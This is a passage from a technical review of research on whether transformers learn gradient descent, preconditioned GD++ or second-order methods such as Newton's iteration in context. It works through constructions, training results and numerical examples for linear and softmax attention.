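√(π/2) · (GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b)) ≈ ab

for small a and b. With a = b = 0.1 this gives 0.0099 instead of 0.01. The network can scale its numbers down before the operation and up again afterwards.

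Their algorithm is SGD with one example per step, so it gives a different answer from the attention construction. On the running example, without the shrinking term and with a step size equivalent to 0.2, the point (1, 2) moves w from 0 to 0.4 and the point (2, 4) then moves it to 1.68. After one pass, the prediction for x = 3 is 5.04. A pass through n examples takes a number of layers proportional to n, while one layer of linear attention handles all the examples at once.

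The longer construction uses parts closer to those of a real transformer, but I would be surprised if training assembled nine specialised layers in exactly this order.

 

### Non-linear functions

So far the layers only fit straight lines. An MLP before the attention layer removes this limit. If the MLP turns each input x into a list of features m(x), the same attention matrices carry out gradient steps on

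(1/2N) Σ ‖Wm(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖².

For example, an MLP that turns x into the pair (x, x²) lets the attention layers fit any parabola through the origin. The gradient steps change only the linear model on top of the features. The transformer's weights determine the features, which are the same functions of x for every prompt. Taking several steps on one loss also requires the features to stay the same from layer to layer, so von Oswald and colleagues use an MLP only in the first block. In *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (2025), the first attention layer and MLP similarly compute features, and a series of identical blocks then runs an approximate form of proximal gradient descent, which follows each gradient step with a correction for a penalty term in the loss.

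Another way is to put the non-linearity into the attention scores. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, use a kernel, a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are and equals the dot product of some features of them, possibly infinitely many. Functional gradient descent changes the prediction function f itself instead of a list of weights:

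f(x) ← f(x) + r Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) K(xᵢ, x),

where r is the step size. If the prediction on an example is too low, the step raises the predictions at all similar inputs. An attention layer whose scores are K(xᵢ, x) does exactly this with nearly the same matrices as before: the key and query matrices are the identity, and the value matrix keeps the label entry and multiplies it by −r. With the plain dot product as the kernel, the method reduces to von Oswald and colleagues' construction.

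This also gives a better account of softmax. With the kernel exp(x · x′/σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity changes, the only difference between the update and softmax attention is that softmax divides the scores by their sum. If σ² = 3 in the running example, the scores for x = 3 before the exponential are 1 and 2. Softmax therefore weights the labels 2 and 4 by 0.27 and 0.73, and a first layer with step size 1 predicts 3.46. The first layer can't predict more than 4 because it takes a weighted average of the labels. Later layers average the residuals.

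Suppose the labels come from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at two inputs have a covariance given by K. Cheng and colleagues also prove that if the attention scores use the same K and the steps are small enough, the prediction approaches the one with the lowest expected squared error as the number of layers grows. It converges because of a geometric series like 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …, which adds up to 6 in the running example. The result doesn't imply that a transformer with few layers is close to optimal, and other scores may need fewer layers. Several heads with different kernels can act as one combined kernel.

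The same matrices also work for more unusual data. In *Continuum Transformers Perform In-Context Learning by Operator Gradient Descent* (2025), each input and label is a function instead of a list of numbers, and the layers perform gradient steps on an operator that maps one function to another. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) moves from regression to classification, using a version of gradient descent that divides the gradient by its length.

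### Training a deep network inside a transformer

The attention constructions above all keep the features or the kernel fixed. Training a neural network also changes its hidden layers. Updating the labels is then not enough, because the effect of changing one weight depends on all the other weights. The transformer therefore has to store the weights of the network it is training (the inner network) and run backpropagation on them.

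*Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) does this for inner networks with two layers, using 2L transformer layers to approximate L steps of gradient descent. Wu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Deep Learning via Transformer Models*, extend it to inner networks with N layers, using (2N + 4)L transformer layers for L steps. Every token carries an example and a full copy of the inner network's weights. For each step, N attention layers run the inner network forwards, one per inner layer. Another attention layer computes the slopes of the activation functions, and an MLP computes the slope of the loss at the output. N multiplication layers then apply the chain rule backwards. A final attention layer averages the gradients over the examples and takes the step, and a final MLP keeps the weights within fixed bounds. A six-layer inner network therefore needs 16 transformer layers per step,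 or 1,600 for a hundred steps.

The width is also a problem. An inner network with six layers, 20 inputs, 20 outputs and 100 units in each hidden layer has 44,000 weights, and every token has to hold all of them, whereas each token in Vaswani and colleagues' base model had 512 numbers. Wu and colleagues estimate that the constructed transformer also needs more computation than training the inner network directly.

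Wu and colleagues describe the inner network as a ReLU network, but their theorem doesn't cover ReLU. The proof requires an activation function whose slope changes smoothly, and the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. The construction also differs from a standard transformer, because its attention layers use ReLU instead of softmax and it includes multiplication layers. Each simulated step has a small error, and the bound on the total error grows exponentially with the number of steps. Their second theorem uses a softmax transformer with only 4L layers, however deep the inner network is. But it relies on a universal approximation result, so it proves that suitable weights exist without giving them.

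In a related design by Panigrahi and colleagues (2024), a transformer fine-tunes a smaller transformer within its own forward pass. According to Wu and colleagues, the design approximates the gradient and updates only the value matrices in the inner model's attention layers.

### Possible weights and trained weights

A construction proves that some setting of the weights carries out gradient descent, but not that training finds this setting. Transformers can also run other algorithms. Akyürek and colleagues give a second construction for ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) that updates the exact solution one example at a time instead of taking gradient steps. This construction needs a width that grows with the square of the number of inputs. They describe their results as limits on the size a transformer needs to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily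 learn" it.

Wu and colleagues trained transformers on data from networks with three, four and six layers. The transformers predicted about as well as networks trained directly on the examples in the prompt, but their weights didn't always match the construction. Similar accuracy is weak evidence that the transformers run gradient descent, since any other good learning method would also produce it.

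von Oswald and colleagues' construction is much easier to test. It fits in one layer, and only two matrix products determine what that layer does, so researchers can train such a layer on random linear functions and compare those products with the formula.

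## Do transformers trained on regression learn gradient descent?

A single layer of linear attention learns gradient descent. When von Oswald and colleagues trained one on random linear functions, its weights nearly matched those in their construction, and later theorems explain why. Networks with more layers, or with softmax attention, learn related algorithms that match gradient descent less closely.

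### Matching least squares

The earliest evidence comes only from comparing outputs. Garg and colleagues tested their 12-layer transformer against three standard methods on random linear functions with 20 inputs. The first method was least squares, which is optimal here. The second averages the labels of the examples nearest to the query, and the third estimates the function's weights by averaging the products yᵢxᵢ. With 20 examples, just enough to determine the function, least squares makes no error. The transformer had a normalised squared error of 0.02, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. With 40 examples, its error was 0.0006. The two simpler methods had much larger errors.

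Averaging yᵢxᵢ gives the same weights as one step of gradient descent from zero with a learning rate of 1. Even with the best learning rate, one step on 40 of these examples leaves an expected error of 21/61, or about 0.34. That is more than 500 times the transformer's error, so the transformer isn't computing one step of gradient descent.

The transformer could still be running many steps of GD. If there are fewer than 20 examples, many functions fit them, and GD from zero converges to the one with the smallest weights. Least squares, as Garg and colleagues use it, picks the same function. They measured how the transformer's prediction changes as the query input varies, and at every prompt length the slope pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the least-squares weights. But any method that reaches the least-squares solution would pass this test, whether or not it uses gradients.

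The learned algorithm also depends on the training tasks. Garg and colleagues trained another transformer on functions that use only 3 of the 20 inputs. It beat least squares and came close to Lasso, a method that favours weights of exactly zero. A transformer trained on small decision trees beat the usual tree-learning methods. Gradient descent on a linear model can't explain those results.

### One layer against one step

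Von Oswald and colleagues simplified the question by using a network with one linear attention layer and one head. Each task was a random linear function with ten inputs and one output, and the prompt held ten noiseless examples. They trained the layer on new tasks at every step. For comparison, they used the same layer with the constructed weights and chose its learning rate by testing values on 10,000 tasks.

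With ten examples and ten unknowns, least squares would give the exact answer. The best single gradient step, however, removes only about half of the expected squared error when inputs are spread evenly over a symmetric range, as they are here. A trained layer that matches gradient descent on this task must therefore make the same errors. This is stronger evidence that the layer has learned gradient descent than if both had given the right answer.

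They compared the two layers on 10,000 new tasks and found almost identical predictions. They also compared sensitivities, the slopes of the prediction with respect to each entry of the test input. Each layer's prediction is linear in the test input, so its ten slopes are the weights of the model it has fitted to the prompt. The slopes agreed closely in direction and size, which rules out the possibility that the layers fit different models that happen to give similar predictions at the test points.

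Different algorithms can still produce the same model, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights. After correcting for differences in scale, they found that the trained layer's two matrix products resembled those of the construction. They then averaged the trained and constructed weights, and the resulting layer had the same loss as the originals. This suggests that both sets of weights encode the same procedure, because averaging weights that encode different procedures would usually produce a layer that carries out neither.

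Von Oswald and colleagues also tested the layer on data unlike its training data, which had inputs between −1 and 1. They widened and narrowed this range, made the functions steeper, and drew inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions. The layer and GD got worse together, whereas a shortcut that only works on the training range would have given different results from GD. GD with a fixed step size should get worse, because doubling the range of the inputs makes the loss four times as steep. The step that was best before then gives about five times the squared error of always answering zero, while least squares would still make no error.

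Finally, von Oswald and colleagues applied the trained layer up to 50 times in a row, although it had been trained for a single use. Both the layer and gradient descent diverged quickly, because their step sizes were suited to a single step. With every update multiplied by 0.75, both losses fell steadily and by the same amount. So the layer has learned an update that can continue from its own output, not just a formula that gives a good answer once.

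Comparing the weights is the most important of these tests. Once the weights match, agreement on new input ranges and under repetition must follow, so those results are more a check on the same finding than separate evidence.

The same paper relaxes two assumptions of the construction. When inputs and labels arrived as separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to match one step of gradient descent, not two. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token, as expected if that layer joins each input to its label. Training took about ten times as long and worked only when the first layer used softmax.

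To test curved functions, von Oswald and colleagues used sine waves and put an MLP before the attention layer. They compared this network with an MLP trained so that one real gradient step on its output layer would fit the examples well. When the two networks started from the same weights, their curves nearly matched both before and after using the examples.

### Where plain gradient descent stops fitting

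The match with plain GD fails as soon as there are two layers. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a network that applies one linear attention layer twice. Early in training its predictions resembled two steps of GD, but then it became more accurate than GD and the resemblance weakened. A variant that they call GD++ fitted much better. Along with each gradient step, GD++ changes the inputs:

x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x

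The columns of X are the inputs in the prompt, and γ is an adjustable number. A linear attention layer can do this with a small change to the construction. The value matrix keeps the input entries instead of setting them to zero, and the projection multiplies them by −γ. The layer transforms the query in the same way as the examples, so the labels are still a linear function of the new inputs.

The matrix XXᵀ describes how steep the loss is in each direction, and the change shrinks the inputs most where the loss is steepest. For prompts with 25 examples, von Oswald and colleagues measured steepness values from 0.097 to 7.7 across 10,000 tasks, a ratio of about 80. With the trained network's γ of 0.099, their formula maps every value in that range to one between 0.095 and 1.5, a ratio of at most 16. A single learning rate then comes closer to suiting all directions.

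With one learning rate and one γ, GD++ matched the two-step network almost perfectly, and averaging the weights worked again. To match a network with five separate layers, GD++ needed a different learning rate and γ for each layer. The predictions then matched and the loss was close to zero, but averaging the weights usually raised the loss, so the evidence for this network comes from its outputs. A 12-layer network with MLPs and four heads per layer also resembled GD++. Deep networks matched less closely far outside the training range.

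Using standard transformer components further weakened the match with gradient descent (GD). A softmax attention layer with one head couldn't match a single step of GD. A layer with two heads came much closer, though its loss was still higher than that of GD. It improved because the unwanted entries in one head's trained weight matrix were nearly the negatives of those in the other, so they cancelled.

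Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size, also reduced accuracy and agreement with GD. Von Oswald and colleagues suspect that the rescaling removes information about the inputs and labels. But on inputs much larger than those in training, the normalised network did better than GD, whose fixed step overshoots badly on such inputs.

### How much do the adjustable numbers explain?

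One objection is that GD++ was fitted after the fact. Plain GD did not fit, so the researchers added γ, and for five layers they had ten numbers to adjust. A flexible enough algorithm can match many others. Another objection is that the result depends on linearity. A linear attention layer can only multiply and add its data, so it may have had few useful algorithms to learn, and finding GD would then reveal more about the layer than about transformers in general.

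The complaint about parameters seems weaker than the one about the name. The matrix products in the five layers have 1,210 entries in total, yet ten fitted numbers reproduce the network's predictions on tasks that weren't used to fit them. The name is fair to question, since changing the inputs isn't a gradient step on the loss for W, but GD++ is still a short, testable description of what the network does.

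Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, also derived GD++ from the training problem instead of fitting it. They studied deep linear attention networks in which each layer can change both the inputs and the labels. They proved that certain weights that carry out a general form of GD++ are a critical point of the training loss, where the loss has no slope. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, the algorithm is the GD++ that von Oswald and colleagues observed. A critical point needn't be a minimum, but in experiments with three layers, trained networks had the predicted structure and a loss near zero, which suggests that this one might be.

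The complaint about linearity is harder to dismiss, and the theorems about single layers largely support it.

### The best a single layer can do

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that one step of GD gives the lowest loss that a single linear attention layer with one head can achieve, averaged over infinitely many prompts. They assume that the entries of the inputs are independent normal variables with equal variance, and that so are the function's weights. The labels may contain normal noise.

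The proof turns the training loss into a distance. For each prompt, the layer applies some weight vector to the query, and the best possible predictor applies the ridge regression solution instead. The loss then equals

constant + average of ‖layer's weights − ridge weights‖².

Training therefore pushes the layer towards ridge regression. It can't get there, because ridge regression needs the inverse of a matrix built from the inputs, and a layer that only multiplies and adds can't compute an inverse. The closest it can come is

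η Σ yᵢxᵢ,

which is one step of GD from zero.

The theorem also determines the learning rate. When the data has no noise and the gradient is averaged over n examples with d inputs each, Ahn and colleagues' formula simplifies to n/(n + d + 1). With ten inputs, the rate is 0.48 for ten examples and 0.99 for a thousand. The rate is lower for short prompts because the average of yᵢxᵢ over a few examples is an imprecise estimate, and a smaller step reduces the resulting error.

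Mahankali and colleagues also prove a more surprising theorem, in which the training labels come from a random neural network with many layers instead of a linear function. The best single layer still carries out one gradient step on a linear model. They think this is likely because the layer can't represent a non-linear algorithm. This supports the objection about linearity, since gradient descent is optimal here partly because the layer can't implement anything better.

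If some inputs vary more than others, plain GD is no longer optimal. Take two inputs with variances 4 and 1. With many examples, one plain step from zero at learning rate 1 gives four times the correct weight for the first input and the correct weight for the second. Lowering the rate to 0.25 fixes the first and makes the second four times too small. Ahn and colleagues proved that the best layer uses preconditioned gradient descent, with a separate step size for each direction:

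1 / (((n + 1)/n) λᵢ + (1/n) Σ λₖ),

where λᵢ is the variance in that direction and the sum covers all directions. In this example the step sizes are 0.20 and 0.63 for ten examples, and 0.25 and 0.99 for a thousand. With many examples they approach 1/λᵢ, which corrects for the variances exactly. With few, the second term makes every step more cautious.

These step sizes are part of the layer's weights. They reflect the average training prompt, and the layer can't recompute them when a new prompt has different variances.

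Less has been proved about transformers with more layers. For two layers, Ahn and colleagues found the optimum only after restricting the weights so that layers can change labels but not inputs and certain matrices are symmetric. The best such network takes two gradient steps with a separate step size for each input. For deeper networks with the same kind of restrictions, they showed that preconditioned gradient descent corresponds to a critical point of the loss. Mahankali and colleagues note that the proof for deeper networks shows that the gradient of the loss can be made arbitrarily small, but not that it reaches zero.

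### When training finds the optimum

A theorem about the lowest loss doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. Even a single linear attention layer has a non-convex loss, so training could in principle get stuck at a higher value.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that under certain conditions training doesn't get stuck and converges to a layer that performs one step of preconditioned GD. They analysed gradient flow, which is GD with infinitely small steps, on the average loss over infinitely many noiseless linear tasks. When the inputs have equal variances, the trained layer differs from von Oswald and colleagues' construction only in step size.

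The proof needs special starting weights, with most entries at zero. The single active entry of the projection-value product starts at a small number σ, and the input part of the key-query product starts as σ times a random matrix of a particular form. With ten inputs of variance 1 and ten examples, σ must be below about 0.55. These conditions keep the two products in balance throughout training. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether other random starting weights also lead to GD.

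Starting weights also matter in practice. Von Oswald and colleagues began with very small weights. This made the inner model start near W = 0 and let them drop the rule that the query token supplies no key or value. Even then, the loss often fell suddenly at a point that depended on the random seed. Using two heads instead of one reduced this problem.

Larger transformers may even learn different algorithms when trained from different random seeds. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* describes a 2024 study of linear regression in which Anwar and colleagues designed prompts to mislead one trained transformer. These prompts often failed to mislead classical learning algorithms or transformers trained from other seeds. If all of these transformers ran the same gradient descent, prompts that misled one should have misled the others.

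The starting point of the inner model matters too. The usual training functions are centred on zero, so W = 0 is a sensible start. If they instead clustered around y = 2x, W = 2 would be better. The construction can start from a nonzero W₀ if the query token's label entry begins at −W₀x, but in most experiments that entry is zero, and a single linear attention layer can't add the missing term exactly. According to the same 2026 paper, a layer followed by an MLP block can simulate one gradient step from a learned starting point. How well a network matches GD therefore depends both on where training starts and on whether the network can represent a good starting point for the inner model.

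The learned step also has limits, which Zhang and colleagues work out. Suppose a layer trains on prompts with ten examples, each with ten inputs of variance 1. It learns a step size of 10/21. On a very long prompt, the average of yᵢxᵢ is almost exactly right, but the layer still multiplies it by 10/21 and returns about 48% of the correct answer. In general, the extra error shrinks like 1/M + 1/N², where M is the length of the test prompt and N is the length of the training prompts, so increasing M can't remove the part that depends on N.

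The layer still predicts well when the labels are noisy, and when the query comes from a different distribution than in training, as long as the prompt is long enough. But it predicts poorly when the examples come from a different distribution. If it is trained on long prompts with inputs of variance 1 and then given a prompt with inputs of variance 4, its answers are about four times too large. Training on prompts with many different variances doesn't solve this, because one fixed matrix can't be right for all of them.

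Zhang and colleagues also trained large transformers with the usual non-linear parts on similar tasks. These were more robust to changes in the inputs, especially after training on varied inputs. The larger networks must therefore adapt to the prompt in a way that the one-layer theory doesn't describe.

### Predicting the next element

All of these networks were trained on ready-made learning problems, whereas a language model only has to predict the next token. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) moved closer to that setting by training transformers to predict the next element of number sequences. Each sequence had its own hidden rule for generating elements from earlier ones.

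In the sequence 1, 2, 4, each element is Φ times the one before. The sequence contains the earlier data points (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query is 4. The inner loss is again half the squared error, now summed over the examples. One gradient step can move the estimate of Φ from 0 to 1, giving a prediction of 4, but the correct next element is 8. The network has to solve a new problem of this kind at every position, using only the elements up to that point.

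The researchers call the procedure a mesa-optimiser, a term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained model that is itself an optimiser with its own objective. Here the objective is the squared error above, and the experiments involve no plans or goals outside the sequence.

Because the mask makes stacked gradient steps inexact, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues propose another design. A series of attention layers first multiplies the current element by an approximate inverse of the matrix that GD++ also uses, and the network then takes a single gradient step. In the small example, that matrix is 1² + 2² = 5, so the layers turn the query 4 into 4/5 = 0.8. One step at learning rate 1 then predicts (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) × 0.8 = 8, which is correct. When each element contains several numbers, approximating the inverse accurately takes many layers.

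Both designs need tokens that contain both an element and the one before it. The researchers looked for such tokens in trained seven-layer transformers with softmax, MLPs and layer normalisation. They used probes, which are simple linear models trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal vectors. A probe on the first attention layer's output could recover the previous element almost perfectly, but it did much worse on elements further back, which the task didn't require. When the researchers hid part of each state, so that one earlier element was no longer enough, the probe could recover the last four. For sequences with non-linear rules, probes on early MLP layers could also recover the hidden state that generated the sequence.

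This matches what the theory predicted in advance. But probes only show that the information is present in the early layers. Joining neighbouring elements is also useful for almost any other way of fitting a rule to a sequence, so these results are weak evidence that the later layers use gradients. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues do conclude that gradient-based learning explains the in-context learning of these networks, but only in the synthetic settings they studied. They also saw in-context learning on tasks given only as examples in the input.

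### Softmax attention and classification

More recent work addresses the linearity objection by studying softmax attention and classification tasks, where the answer is a class, as it is when a language model chooses a token.

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, placed five random class centres on a sphere and gave each example the class of its nearest centre. A prompt contained 100 labelled examples and a query. Before any learning, a linear classifier with zero weights gives all five classes the same probability. One gradient step on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, then gives class c the score

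(η/n) Σ k(xᵢ, x), summed over the examples of class c,

where k is the dot product for linear attention. For softmax attention and inputs of length 1, k is a kernel that falls off with distance, and the layer also divides by the sum of the similarities, as it does in regression. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret this division as a learning rate that adapts to the context. It gets smaller when many examples lie close to the query.

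They compared trained layers with these formulas on 512 prompts, using the loss, the probability of the correct class and how spread out the probabilities were. The linear and softmax layers had each learned the corresponding solution. Softmax did better on the difficult versions of the task, but only with both the distance-based similarity and the adaptive rate.

The result extends the match to the standard form of attention, but "gradient descent" is a looser description here because the learning rate depends on the query. In ordinary training it can't, since training ends before the query arrives. The same formula also describes kernel smoothing, a weighted average of the labels in which nearby examples count more, which statisticians have used since 1964. Von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that in a single layer, one gradient step from zero is equivalent to kernel smoothing.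 They argued that the two interpretations differ only in deeper networks, where later layers work on what earlier ones left unexplained. An experiment on one layer therefore can't support the gradient interpretation over the simpler one.

*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* does cover several layers. Each example has an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, and zᵢ is their product. The network keeps a weight vector θ in one token and tries to make every θ · zᵢ positive, which means that it classifies every example correctly. The loss is exponential:

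L = Σ exp(−θ · zᵢ).

The negative gradient is Σ exp(−θ · zᵢ) zᵢ. Dividing it by the loss L, rather than by its own length, turns the exponentials into exactly the softmax weights for the scores −θ · zᵢ, which add up to 1. If two examples have θ · z equal to 0 and 2, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the example that θ classifies less confidently gets most of the weight. Plain gradient steps become tiny once the loss is low, and the division prevents this.

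A softmax transformer with L layers can perform L such steps exactly. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, more layers bring θ closer to the direction that leaves the widest gap between them.

The 2026 paper also proves that a single softmax layer, trained to copy one step of plain gradient descent, converges quickly to a unique best solution. That solution performs normalised gradient descent, even though the layer was trained to copy the plain kind. Applying the trained layer repeatedly gives a deep network that also works on new data distributions.

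So softmax attention can learn a form of gradient descent exactly, which answers part of the linearity objection. The other part remains, because the layer's arithmetic again determines which version of gradient descent it learns. The training is also less natural than in the regression experiments. This layer was trained to output the result of a gradient step, whereas von Oswald and colleagues' layer learned gradient descent when trained only to output the correct answer.

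## Which learning algorithm do these transformers run, if not plain gradient descent?

Deep transformers trained on linear regression come close to the least-squares solution, but many algorithms can produce that solution. Gradient descent reaches it after enough steps, Newton's method needs fewer steps, and direct methods compute it from a formula. To find out which one a network uses, researchers have to examine its intermediate layers or give it inputs on which the algorithms produce different answers. For deep networks, algorithms that use the curvature of the loss fit the results better than plain gradient descent does, but no single algorithm fits all the observations.

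### Why matching predictions aren't enough

On the prompt (1, 2), (2, 4) with the query 3, one gradient step at learning rate 0.2 predicts 3. Ridge regression can make the same prediction. It minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty λw², and with a single input the solution is

w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + λ).

With λ = 5, this gives w = 10/10 = 1 and again a prediction of 3. Doubling every number in the examples gives (2, 4) and (4, 8). The function is still y = 2x, but the gradient step now predicts 12 and ridge regression predicts 4.8, while least squares still predicts 6. Zhang and colleagues argue that trained transformers don't implement least squares, because rescaling the examples makes the transformers' predictions worse.

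A network's intermediate layers give more evidence of which algorithm it runs than its final output does. If each layer carries out a certain number of steps of an algorithm, the error should fall from layer to layer at that algorithm's typical rate. Researchers can also vary the condition number, which is the ratio of the loss's greatest curvature to its least. Doubling it roughly doubles the number of steps that gradient descent needs, but adds only about one step for Newton's method.

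Researchers can probe the layers for intermediate values, but this only helps if the candidate algorithms compute different ones. The strongest test is potentially an intervention, in which a researcher changes something inside the network and checks whether the rest of it responds as the algorithm would.

### Newton's iteration

Least squares has the closed formula w = S⁻¹b, where S = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and b = Σ yᵢxᵢ. The matrix S describes the curvature of the loss, and inverting it is the hard part. Newton's iteration starts from a rough guess M at the inverse and improves it with

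M ← 2M − MSM.

This takes only multiplication and subtraction, which suits attention layers. Methods that use curvature this way are called second-order, while gradient descent is first-order because it uses only slopes.

In the running example, S = 5 and b = 10, so M should end up at 0.2. Starting from 0.1, the iteration gives 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992. The corresponding predictions for x = 3 are 3, 4.5, 5.625 and 5.977. Gradient descent at rate 0.2 makes exactly these predictions after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps.

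The doubling comes from what each method does to the error. After k gradient steps of size α from zero, the remaining error is (I − αS)ᵏ times the original one. Newton's iteration, started from M = αI, squares this factor each time:

I − M_new S = (I − MS)².

The difference is much larger on a badly conditioned problem. Suppose the loss has curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and the error has to shrink to one millionth of its original size. The best fixed step size for gradient descent is 2/(100 + 1), which multiplies the size of the error in both directions by 99/101, or about 0.98, at each step, so gradient descent needs 691 steps. Newton's iteration, started from the same multiple of the identity, needs 10.

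| Newton iterations | Equivalent gradient steps | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 512 | 0.000036 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0000000013 |

Plain gradient descent isn't the strongest first-order method, however. Methods that also reuse information from earlier steps would need about 73 steps here.

### Matching layers to iterations

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared these rates with the layers of a trained transformer. They used Garg and colleagues' task, with 20 inputs and up to 40 examples, and a 12-layer network with the architecture of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. After training, they froze the network and fitted a new linear readout to each layer to get a prediction from each one. For each layer, they then looked for the number of Newton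 iterations, or gradient steps, that produced the most similar errors.

Between layers 3 and 9, each layer matched about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the network grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The comparison is no longer useful in the last few layers, because both the network and Newton's iteration have essentially reached the least-squares solution.

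Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with badly conditioned inputs. Half of the directions had variance 100 and the other half variance 1, and the directions themselves changed at random from prompt to prompt, so that no fixed rescaling could help. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as before. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. (Their Newton iteration starts from a multiple of S rather than of the identity. This squares the condition number, and would raise the 10 iterations in the example above to 17.)

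This is strong evidence against one plain gradient step per layer. The case for Newton's iteration itself is weaker, because BFGS, a method that builds up its own estimate of the curvature, also showed a steady layer-by-layer match. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the network approximates "some second-order method". Conjugate gradient and a limited-memory version of BFGS both converged more slowly than the transformer.

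Fu and colleagues also construct a transformer that runs k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. Each token stores the product of M with its own input instead of the whole matrix, so the width only has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs. This fits their finding that trained networks with one head per layer could imitate least squares on 20 inputs with a width of 32, but not with smaller widths. But the construction performs one iteration per layer, while the trained network matched three per layer, so the construction can't fully describe what the trained network does.

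*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) offers part of an explanation. A linear attention layer multiplies three copies of its input together, so two layers can produce up to the ninth power of a matrix. Two iterations of Newton's method reach only the seventh power, while two iterations of a third-order variant, which cubes the error instead of squaring it, reach the seventeenth. Giannou and colleagues trained linear attention networks with one to six layers on problems with ten inputs, and the outputs fell between those of Newton's method and the third-order variant, as these powers suggest. This limit doesn't cover the softmax and MLPs in Fu and colleagues' network.

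Newton's method takes more computation for logistic regression than for linear regression, because the curvature depends on the current weights and the network has to recompute and invert it at every step. Giannou and colleagues' construction for this needs at least 11 layers per step. They also trained a transformer that got similar results with far fewer layers, but its training target was the solutions that Newton's method finds, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how it computes them.

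### Is GD++ a second-order method?

The second-order results seem to conflict with von Oswald and colleagues' finding that deep linear attention networks run GD++, a form of preconditioned gradient descent. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, resolve much of this conflict. They trained linear attention networks to fill in the missing block of a matrix. The running example has this form:

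| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Labels | 2 | 4 | ? |

The second row must be a multiple of the first, so the missing number is 6. The training matrices were larger, typically 20 by 20, with condition numbers around 1,000.

To find the algorithm, Lutz and colleagues simplified the trained weights and checked that the network still worked. Cutting the heads in each layer from eight to one hardly changed the error. They then grouped similar weights and removed the small ones, which left three numbers per layer. The resulting rule reproduced the internal state of every layer, with a mean squared difference below 0.0006.

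For ordinary regression, this rule is the same as GD++. Lutz and colleagues prove that it converges at a second-order rate, so the number of layers it needs grows only logarithmically with the condition number. It can therefore count as either preconditioned gradient descent or a second-order method. Fu and colleagues' comparison rules out plain gradient descent but not GD++. In a footnote, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that Vladymyrov and colleagues later found a variant of gradient descent that can imitate Newton's iteration.

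Lutz and colleagues simplified the weights and checked that the network behaved as predicted, which is close to an intervention. A more direct intervention would change a value during the forward pass. If a researcher halved the remaining error I − MS at one layer, gradient descent would leave the final error at half its usual size. Newton's iteration would leave it at a quarter of its usual size after one more iteration and a sixteenth after two. This test would require knowing where a softmax transformer stores M, if it stores it at all.

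### Effects of depth and noise

The algorithm also depends on the network's size and training data. Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes on linear regression and compared them with standard methods on prompts with fewer examples than input variables. Methods that would agree on longer prompts can give different answers on these.

With noiseless data and eight inputs, a 16-layer transformer closely matched least squares. One step of gradient descent best matched a single-layer network, though not closely. Ridge regression best matched networks with two to four layers, and least squares best matched those with eight or more. This pattern is consistent with a network approximating the best predictor as well as its layers allow, but it does not support the idea that every network runs the same algorithm for a different number of steps.

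Width had a similar effect. Networks needed a width of about 16 to behave like ridge regression on 8 inputs, and 32 on 16 inputs, so the required width doubled when the number of inputs doubled. In Akyürek and colleagues' construction it would roughly quadruple, so the trained networks must use their width more efficiently.

They also trained probes to recover two values from the internal vectors, b = Σ yᵢxᵢ and the least-squares weights. In a problem with four inputs, b became readable around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12, which fits a network that first summarises the examples and then solves for the weights. Probes did worse on networks trained with one fixed function, which don't need to learn from the prompt. Recovering these two values can't distinguish the candidate algorithms, because ridge regression and Newton's iteration both need b, which is also the direction of the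 first gradient step from zero, and all these methods should reach the same weights on noiseless data if they run for long enough. Probing for Newton's intermediate matrices might distinguish them. The probes also worked better when they were nonlinear, although the constructions store these values in a form that a linear probe could read.

### The Bayesian account

Another explanation starts from the training objective. Each training prompt presents a task drawn from a distribution, which acts as a prior. For a given prompt, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the Bayesian posterior mean, the average of the possible answers weighted by their probability given the examples. A sufficiently large and well-trained network should come close to this prediction, whatever procedure it uses.

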